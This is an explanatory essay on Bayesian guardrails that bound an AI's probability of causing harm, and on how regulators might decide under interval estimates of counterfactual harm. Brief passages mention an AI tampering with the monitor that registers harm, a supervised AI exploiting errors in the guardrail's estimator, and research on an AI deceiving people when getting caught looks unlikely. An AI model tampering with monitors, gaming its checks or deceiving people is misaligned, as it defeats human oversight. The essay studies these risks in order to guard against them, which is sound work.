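Without those conditions, the posterior weight of the true theory may never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never drops below δP\*, however long the AI runs.

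The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. If the true theory produces the data, W does not rise on average. In the valve example, W starts at 2. If the 1% theory is true, a successful use lowers W to about 1.91, and a failure raises it to 11. The average is 0.99 × 1.91 + 0.01 × 11, which is 2 again. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k to 1/δ shows that the true theory's weight has at most a δ chance of ever falling to δ times its starting value.

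The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δP\*, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true probability, for every action at every time.

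For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. Nobody knows P\*, because nobody knows which theory is true, so a developer who chooses α and δ gets a guarantee that covers only theories with a prior weight above α/δ.

### The exploding bandit

The team tested these guardrails in a game where an agent chooses among ten arms for up to 25 turns. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and learns from its rewards.

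If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the game ends. The threshold is about the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms tend to be the most dangerous. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit C. If it forbids every arm, the game also ends. The table summarises the results over 10,000 games per setting.

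| Guardrail uses | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory | Almost none for small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| The posterior average | None for small C, many for larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| The credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it forbids almost everything |
| The credible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher, until early deaths cut games short |
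| The largest product | Few | Low, much as with α near 0 |

In this game, with α in the middle of its range, the cautious credible set did about as well as the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail that used the true theory also allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because the limit applies to each turn separately. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of dying.

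The theorem guarantees little at most settings of α. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the bound is guaranteed to hold in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of games, which falls to zero when α reaches about 0.001. In the tests, the bound held much more often than this at larger α, but that was due to the safer arms. For arms with a real explosion risk of one half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

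The agent's list of theories included the true one by design, so the experiment measures how much caution reduces the agent's performance but doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing from the list.

### When no evidence can separate the theories

Bayes' rule changes the ratio of two theories' weights only if they give different probabilities to the data:

posterior ratio = prior ratio × (probability of the data under A ÷ probability of the data under B).

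If A and B always predict the same data, the last factor is 1 and the ratio never changes. This is usually the case with counterfactual harm. For example, the AI controller that lowers a person's risk of harm from 0.012 to 0.010 has a counterfactual harm of 0 under the overlap model and 0.01 under the separation model, and no trial can distinguish the two models.

Suppose a developer gives these two models prior weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and sets α at 0.004. The table also shows the results for weights of 0.998 and 0.002. The limit on counterfactual harm is 0.0001, as in ARIA's example.

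| Method | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.998 and 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.001, fails | 0.00002, passes |
| Highest value in the credible set | 0.01, fails | 0, passes |
| Full interval | 0 to 0.01, undecided | 0 to 0.01, undecided |

The posterior average passes whenever the separation model has a prior weight below 0.01, so a developer could pass by choosing a favourable prior. No data would correct that choice, and even a trial with a billion patients would leave every number in the table the same.

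The credible set is safer with the first pair of weights because it doesn't discount the model with a weight of 0.1. With the second pair, it excludes the separation model. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers a model with a prior weight of 0.002 at δ = 0.05 only if α is below 0.0001. But a reader who saw only the bound of 0 would not know about this condition.

The rule for independent data can also fail, because it requires theories that predict different data. If the first model had a counterfactual harm of 0.002 instead of 0, and the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the products would be 0.0018 and 0.001. The guardrail would then return 0.002 forever, even if the true value were 0.01.

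The team discusses a similar pair of theories, one with a variable that records whether harm has occurred and another with a variable that records whether the monitoring system has registered harm. While the monitoring works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. A small enough α will probably keep both in the credible set, so if tampering with the monitor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail may be able to veto the first attempt to tamper.

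### From one prior to all of them

Economists have studied this problem in their own models. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, split the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data cannot. They calculate the posterior mean for every possible choice of the second part and report the range. For the AI controller, that range is again the full interval, 0 to 0.01. In general, as data accumulate, the range approaches the identified set if that set has no gaps.

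A single prior can also make an interval too narrow. In the coin-flip trial, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.5. An analyst who starts with equal weight on all those values will still report a 90% interval of 0.025 to 0.475 after unlimited data. This inner approximation leaves out possible values, and a more concentrated prior could shrink it to almost nothing. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied their method to a standard model of US monetary policy, every 90% range they reported for the effects included zero. Under the weakest assumptions, the conclusions of an ordinary Bayesian analysis came largely from the prior.

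The posterior average can still be useful. If engineers know which faults cause blackouts, their reasons for favouring the overlap model are evidence that the trial does not contain and that the full interval ignores. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that a prior built into an AI by its designer is part of what needs evaluating, so it makes little sense to judge the AI by that same prior. If so, a regulator should calculate the average with its own weights rather than the designer's.

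In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) consider a limited set of priors, because researchers often can't justify a single prior but know enough to rule some out. For example, if experts agree only that the separation model deserves a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, the average harm is between 0.0005 and 0.002. All of them should conclude that it exceeds the limit of 0.0001, even though the full interval included values on both sides of that limit.

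### Is the true theory on the list?

Both theorems fail if the true theory isn't among those the AI considers. The team gives the example of a fair coin and an AI that considers only two theories, under which heads comes up 60% or 40% of the time. The AI's weights on the two theories swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in one and then in the other.

Suppose heads means harm, the two theories start with equal weights, and α is 0.004. Whenever there have been at least 14 more tails than heads, the credible set contains only the 40% theory, so the bound of 0.4 is below the true risk of 0.5. This is certain to happen eventually, and to keep happening.

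If the true theory is not among the candidates and the data are independent, the weight settles on the theories that are statistically closest to it. But a theory can predict ordinary situations almost perfectly and still be wrong about the rare one in which an action causes harm.

For a drug trial with two treatments and a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can prove that the four kinds of patient cover every possibility. For an AI that writes software, advises patients and negotiates contracts, nobody can prove that a list of hypotheses includes the true one. That would require knowing how all the relevant parts of the world work, and anyone who knew that would not need the list. Even in the drug trial, the share of patients harmed can take any value in a range. A prior spread smoothly over that range gives each exact value zero weight, so the theorems, which require the truth to have positive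 weight, do not apply.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a related result for an AI that can gain by deceiving people. In its model, the AI's long-run behaviour depends on which probabilities of getting caught it can represent, not on the true probability. The paper suggests limiting the AI to pessimistic beliefs, so that deception never looks worthwhile. A guardrail could likewise work without the true theory if its credible set always contained a theory that predicted at least as much harm. But a pessimistic theory that predicts the data badly will lose posterior weight and drop out of the set.

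*SafeCommit* (2026), which certifies actions against a set of plausible worlds, makes a weaker assumption. The set must include the alternatives that matter for safety, but it need not fully describe the environment. The guarantee includes the risk of missing one of these alternatives as an extra error term. This makes the assumption explicit, but someone still has to estimate the term, and the paper leaves open how to do so when the true world is only partly observable.

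### Other limits and later work

The team presents its theorems as a template and lists six open problems. The guardrail may be far too cautious, because some simple theories that fit any amount of data predict harm from harmless actions. It is hard to calculate the posterior weights, and also hard to search for the most cautious plausible theory at run time. Complete theories of the world may be too large to use, so the bounds may need to work with partial ones. Somebody has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, which the supervised AI might learn to exploit.

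A mentor who takes over in risky situations might remedy excessive caution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that a certain Bayesian agent would rarely need to hand over control. However, the test for when to do so is undecidable, meaning no program can always carry it out.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives an example of how approximation errors can make a planner fail. A learned planner matches an ideal Bayesian planner arbitrarily closely on the training data, and both correctly decide that they need no help. The learned planner then picks an action that fails, while the ideal planner picks one that succeeds.

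### Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to predict and explain the world without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

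*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for the system, which would learn to approximate a Bayesian posterior. The argument still assumes that the model class contains the true causal model. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

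That helps get the true theory onto the list, but it doesn't help give it enough weight. Under their prior, a theory's weight falls exponentially with the length of its description. If each extra bit halved the weight, a theory that took 1,000 bits to write down would start at about 10⁻³⁰¹. A credible set guaranteed to keep it would need an even smaller α, and would probably include so many strange theories that the guardrail would veto everything.

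The new argument also measures harm differently, as the increase in the log-odds of a harmful event when the system releases an answer instead of withholding it. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. This measure needs only the probability of harm in each case, so it avoids cross-world assumptions. But even under the separation model, it would give the AI controller a score of zero, because the controller lowers the overall risk.

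The log-odds scale is also very sensitive to changes in small risks. Doubling a risk of one in a million scores 0.69, while raising a risk from 20% to 25% scores only 0.29. That sensitivity may suit catastrophes, which should be extremely rare, but it would be a strange way to limit common injuries.

The main theorem gives an upper bound of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the log-odds of harm too far even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

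They argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot does severe harm only if the guardrail misjudges 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem doesn't assume independence, and real mistakes could easily share a cause. If one misunderstanding of mental illness caused all of them, the chance could be close to 1%.

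Even a small C × R would not bound real-world harm, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior's own predictions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that the risks from many individually acceptable answers will not add up to an unacceptable risk.

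## Deciding when the interval contains both safe and unsafe values

Bengio's guardrail vetoes an action if any plausible theory puts the risk of harm above a limit. A regulator could reasonably apply a different rule to an interval, and different rules can lead to different decisions.

Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse the AI controller that lowers a person's overall risk of harm from 0.012 to 0.010. The controller's probability of counterfactual harm is between 0 and 0.010, and the limit on that probability is 0.001, ten times the limit in ARIA's example.

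### What the regulator could gain or lose

Among 10,000 people, 120 come to harm if the regulator refuses the controller and 100 if it approves it. Let N be the number of people the controller harms who would otherwise have been safe. N could be anything from 0 to 100, and the controller saves N + 20 people.

If the regulator weighs harm and benefit equally, N cancels out, as it did for the drug trial, and the regulator should approve. A limit on counterfactual harm therefore makes sense only for a regulator that gives harm extra weight. With Dawid and Senn's weight of three, approval is worth

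(N + 20) − 3N = 20 − 2N,

which is zero when N is 10. That is 10 people in 10,000, or exactly the limit of 0.001.

| Decision | N = 0 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve for everyone | 20 | 0 | −180 |
| Approve for a random 10% | 2 | 0 | −18 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Worst case, regret and maximality

Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the regulator picks the option whose worst result is best. Approving could score −180 and refusing never scores below 0, so the regulator refuses. With these payoffs, it would approve a system only if the upper bound on harm were below the limit. The rule ignores the benefits lost by refusing, so the regulator would still refuse if the best case for approving were worth 20,000 instead of 20 and the worst case stayed the same.

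Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. A decision's regret in a given model is how far it falls short of the best decision for that model. The regulator picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Refusing has a regret of 20 if N is 0, and approving for everyone has a regret of 180 if N is 100, so the regulator refuses if these are the only two options.

But Manski shows that a planner who can split the population should do so whenever the better treatment is uncertain. If the regulator approves the controller for a share δ of people, the regret is 20(1 − δ) when N is 0 and 180δ when N is 100. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at δ = 0.1, where both are 18. In general, the share for treatment B is

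M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)],

where M(B) is the most that B could gain over A, and M(A) the most that A could gain over B.

Maximality, a rule associated with Peter Walley, excludes an option only if some other option is better in every model. Approving is better when N is below 10 and refusing is better when it is above 10, so the regulator may do either, or approve for any share in between. The rule would exclude a version of the controller that harmed just as many people and saved fewer, but it doesn't determine whether to approve the controller itself.

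The next table adds a narrower interval, for which approval is worth between −10 and 20.

| Rule | Harm between 0 and 0.010 | Harm between 0 and 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Refuse | Refuse |
| Minimax regret, all or nothing | Refuse | Approve |
| Minimax regret, splitting allowed | Approve for 10% | Approve for 67% |
| Maximality | Either | Either |

Manski prefers minimax regret because a decision with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every model. Some object that splitting people between treatments treats equals unequally. Manski replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand, but accepts that they end up with different treatments.

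Regret can also replace the usual error rates in a statistical test. Medical researchers conventionally allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, whatever the stakes. Suppose a study could distinguish N = 0 from N = 100, with a 5% chance of approving the harmful controller and a 20% chance of refusing the harmless one. Manski multiplies the chance of each error by the loss it would cause, to get 0.05 × 180 = 9 and 0.20 × 20 = 4. Wrongly approving is the more serious error here, so the regulator should demand stronger evidence before approving, even if it then refuses harmless systems more often.

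### An option nobody would choose

Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) gives the example of a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. The fall broke either one cupcake or ten, and the client will accept the delivery only if it broke one.

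| Option | One broken | Ten broken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

The robot should check. But if someone adds an option that wins or loses 20,000, the largest regret rises to 14,999 for checking and stays at 10,000 for continuing, so the robot should continue, even though nobody has learned anything new about the cupcakes.

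A developer could exploit this by also submitting an aggressive version of the controller that doubles every payoff, to 40 in the best case and −360 in the worst. Refusing the original would then have a regret of 40 if N is 0, and the share that minimises the largest regret would rise from 10% to 20%. The worst-case rule doesn't have this weakness, but a regulator that uses minimax regret should fix the list of options itself.

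### Weighting regret by the evidence

The robot could instead assign probabilities and maximise expected utility, but its choice would then be very sensitive to those probabilities. It should check if the probabilities are equal, continue if there is a 51% probability of one broken cupcake, and go back if there is a 51% probability of ten.

Halpern and Leung instead multiply each hypothesis's regret by a weight. The weights all start at 1. After new evidence, a hypothesis's weight is the probability of that evidence under the hypothesis, divided by the highest probability of the evidence under any hypothesis. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this evidence is 0.90 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake hypothesis falls to 0.39. The largest weighted regret is then about 3,900 for continuing and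 4,999 for checking, so the robot should continue. Weighting discounts unlikely hypotheses more gradually than the cut-off in Bengio's credible set.

No trial of the controller can distinguish the overlap model, where N is 0, from the separation model, where N is 100. Their weights therefore stay at 1, and the regulator is again using ordinary minimax regret.

Evidence about how accidents happen might help distinguish the two models. Suppose that in 90% of accidents under the overlap model and 30% under the separation model, investigators expect to find a fault that began before the controller acted. If they find one in each of two independent accidents, the weight of the separation model falls to (0.3/0.9)², or 1/9. Approving for everyone then has a weighted regret of 20, the same as refusing, and the best share is 50%. But both percentages would rest on engineering judgement.

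### Approval in stages

Manski extends the splitting rule to decisions over several periods and calls the result adaptive diversification. In each period, the planner applies minimax regret to a new group of people, using whatever is known by then. Random assignment within each group serves as an experiment, and the results can change the share of the next group assigned to each treatment. The rule doesn't require early patients to sacrifice anything for later ones, because each split is the best for its own group by the minimax-regret standard.

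A first stage that only counts accidents would not narrow the interval, even with the roughly 43,000 people per group that researchers usually need to distinguish a risk of 0.010 from 0.012. The first stage should instead record something that predicts who is in danger, like the warning light in the earlier example. It might find, for instance, that such a light comes on for 130 people in every 10,000, with a few false alarms.

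| Warning light | People | Harmed without the controller | Harmed with it | Most who could be counterfactually harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 130 | 117 | 98 | 13 |
| Off | 9,870 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 120 | 100 | 15 |

Only 13 of the people with a warning would have been safe without the controller, so the controller can counterfactually harm at most 13 of them. The upper bound for the whole population falls from 0.010 to 0.0015, and the minimax-regret share rises from 10% to 67%. A second useful measurement could bring the upper bound below 0.001, and the regulator could then approve the controller for everyone under any of the rules. A regulator that followed the worst-case rule would not have allowed the pilot, because the pilot's worst case is −18.

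Staged approval also depends on the later groups responding like the earlier ones. A developer that retrains its controller between stages breaks that condition, and the regulator might have to start again.

*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) distinguishes the options a decision-maker can still choose from the options that count when calculating regret. After the pilot, the regulator can no longer approve the controller for everyone from the start. It should decide in advance whether lost options still count, because including them can change the next decision, as the aggressive version did.

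### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Some philosophers object to using intervals for beliefs. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has an exact probability. Suppose someone's probability of rain is the interval from 10% to 80%, and they know they are about to be offered two bets, one right after the other.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected value |
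|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 |

If the person considers each bet separately, maximality permits them to refuse both, and the worst-case rule requires them to. Yet accepting both guarantees a $5 gain. Elga concludes that these rules are wrong and that there is no better rule for intervals.

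One alternative is to act on the midpoint, 45%, which means accepting both bets. Elga asks why evidence too vague to support an exact probability should support an exact price for a bet. A second is to narrow the interval after refusing Bet A, so that Bet B looks attractive. The person would then have changed their mind about the rain without learning anything about it. A third is to refuse Bet A only with a plan to accept Bet B. Elga replies that someone who cares only about money has no reason to keep that plan, because Bet B pays the same whether or not they were offered Bet A.

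Defenders of intervals disagree about what to give up. Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. In *Unsharp sharpness*, Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga's objection. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler (2014) answer that Elga treats choosing step by step as equivalent to choosing a whole plan in advance, an equivalence that holds for exact probabilities but not for intervals. If the person compares whole plans, accepting both bets beats refusing both in every model, so maximality no longer permits refusing both, and the worst-case rule also favours accepting both.

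Minimax regret leads the person to accept both bets even when they are offered one at a time. For a choice between two options like these, it always agrees with the midpoint rule, so Elga's complaint about exact prices applies to it. But the exact price comes from the decision rule, and the interval still shows readers how little the evidence settles, which seems a good enough reason to keep the interval.

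The example shows why regulators should consider related applications together. Suppose one controller works well only if patients have some hidden trait, and another works well only if they don't. A regulator that applied the worst-case rule to each application separately might refuse both, even if approving both would guarantee a benefit. A regulator also has a reason that Elga's bettor lacks to keep its plans, because developers and patients rely on its published policy.

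### When learning a fact widens the interval

Another problem is dilation, in which an interval widens whatever the result of an observation. Pedersen and Wheeler credit Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) with the first systematic study of dilation, and illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin.

Each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. If the second always differs from the first, the probability that both land heads is 0. If it always matches, the probability is 1/2. Now suppose an observer sees the second toss land heads. The probability that the first also landed heads is

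Pr(both heads) / Pr(second heads) = (0 to 1/2) / (1/2) = 0 to 1.

If the second toss lands tails, the same calculation gives 0 to 1. The observer starts with an exact probability of 1/2 for the first toss and ends up with no information about it, whichever way the second toss lands.

The same thing happens with counterfactual harm. Before the controller acts, a person's probability of harm under inaction is exactly 0.012. If the person comes to harm under the controller, the probability that they would have been harmed under inaction is between 0 and 1. If they stay safe, it is between about 0.0020 and 0.0121. An accident investigator asking whether the victim would have been hurt anyway therefore starts with a much wider interval than anyone had before the accident.

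Critics see this as a reason to reject intervals, because free information should not make anyone worse off on average. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the first toss landed heads. Before seeing the second toss, the observer expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Afterwards, the ticket's expected value could be as low as zero, so under the worst-case rule the observer would refuse it, and might pay not to see the second toss.

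Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation requires the two events to be possibly dependent. If the observer knows that the tosses are independent, the probability stays at 1/2. When the observer doesn't know this, the wider interval seems reasonable, because what the second toss reveals about the first depends on an unknown connection. (Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed general conditions for dilation, which Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed to be false, but the coin example doesn't depend on them.)

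The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* points out that the interval also leaves out information contained in the full set of probabilities. In every model of the coin, the probability of heads on the first toss given heads on the second and the probability of heads on the first given tails on the second add up to 1. A plan to buy the ticket whatever the second toss shows therefore gains 10 cents on average in every model, so an observer who commits to it in advance loses nothing by looking. Similarly, a regulator can set its policy before any accident, when the relevant probability intervals are narrower, instead of making a new rule after each one.

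### Who chooses the models?

Each of these rules starts from a set of models, and the choice of set can matter more than the choice of rule. The table below gives five intervals for the controller, each of which also uses the assumptions and data from the rows above it.

| Added assumption or data | Counterfactual harm |
|---|---|
| None, so people in deployment may be entirely unlike those in the pilot | 0 to 1 |
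| Deployment matches the pilot, using the overall risks alone | 0 to 0.010 |
| The warning light | 0 to 0.0015 |
| For a random half of people, the controller never causes harm that inaction would have avoided | 0 to 0.00075 |
| The same is true for everyone | 0 |

A developer can pass by adopting the assumptions in the fourth or fifth row, which exclude every model with too much harm. Manski calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy". It doesn't have to be deliberate, because journals and the public also reward strong findings and simple recommendations.

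Incentives also affect which data exist. Drug companies usually test a new drug at one dose, which for cancer drugs is often the highest that patients can tolerate. Manski explains that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration depends mainly on whether the drug works, and that splitting the same number of patients among several doses would make this harder to prove. As a result, regulators have little evidence about lower, less toxic doses.

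A critic can widen the interval just as easily if others concede that one situation in 1,000 could be unlike anything in the pilot. The controller might cause harm in all of those situations, which adds about 0.001 to the upper bound and uses up the whole limit. Somebody has to judge which unfamiliar situations to take seriously, because decision theory starts from a list of possibilities and has no way to handle those nobody has thought of.

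Several dozen groups run climate models, and usually nobody chooses which models to compare; a comparison includes those whose teams decided to take part. One climate scientist calls this "model democracy". It avoids arguments about which models to exclude, but the range of their forecasts isn't designed to cover every credible possibility. Researchers then often average the forecasts, which hides even that range.

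### Making the choice visible

The easiest remedy is to require developers to publish the assumptions behind each bound. An engineer who knows the system can then challenge a particular assumption instead of the whole result. But the developer still chooses the assumptions, and most readers can't judge them.

Layered bounds make selective reporting harder. Those in the table show that the decision changes between the third and fourth rows. The controller meets the limit if at least one third of people respond in the favourable way (the breakdown point), so experts can focus on whether that is plausible. But a developer could still put its most convenient assumption early in the sequence, where it looks modest. For assumptions that don't build on each other, the regulator should ask for separate sequences, like those Manski and Nagin used for their two models of judges.

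An outside body with no financial interest in approval could choose the models and apply the same standard to every applicant. It would have its own bias if the public blamed it for visible injuries but not for the people an approved system would have saved. It would also know less than the developer about how the system works. In Manski's scheme, society decides what counts as a good outcome and researchers decide which possibilities are credible, but that division is less reassuring when the researchers work for the applicant.

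It seems best to combine the two roles. The outside body would set the layers and their order before anyone saw the results, and the developer would calculate a bound for each layer, with a certificate where possible. Anyone could propose excluding a model by giving evidence against it, or adding one by showing that it fits the data and explaining how the harm could happen. The works discussed here do not settle whether any regulator or safety standard already requires layered bounds or published assumptions for claims about counterfactual harm.
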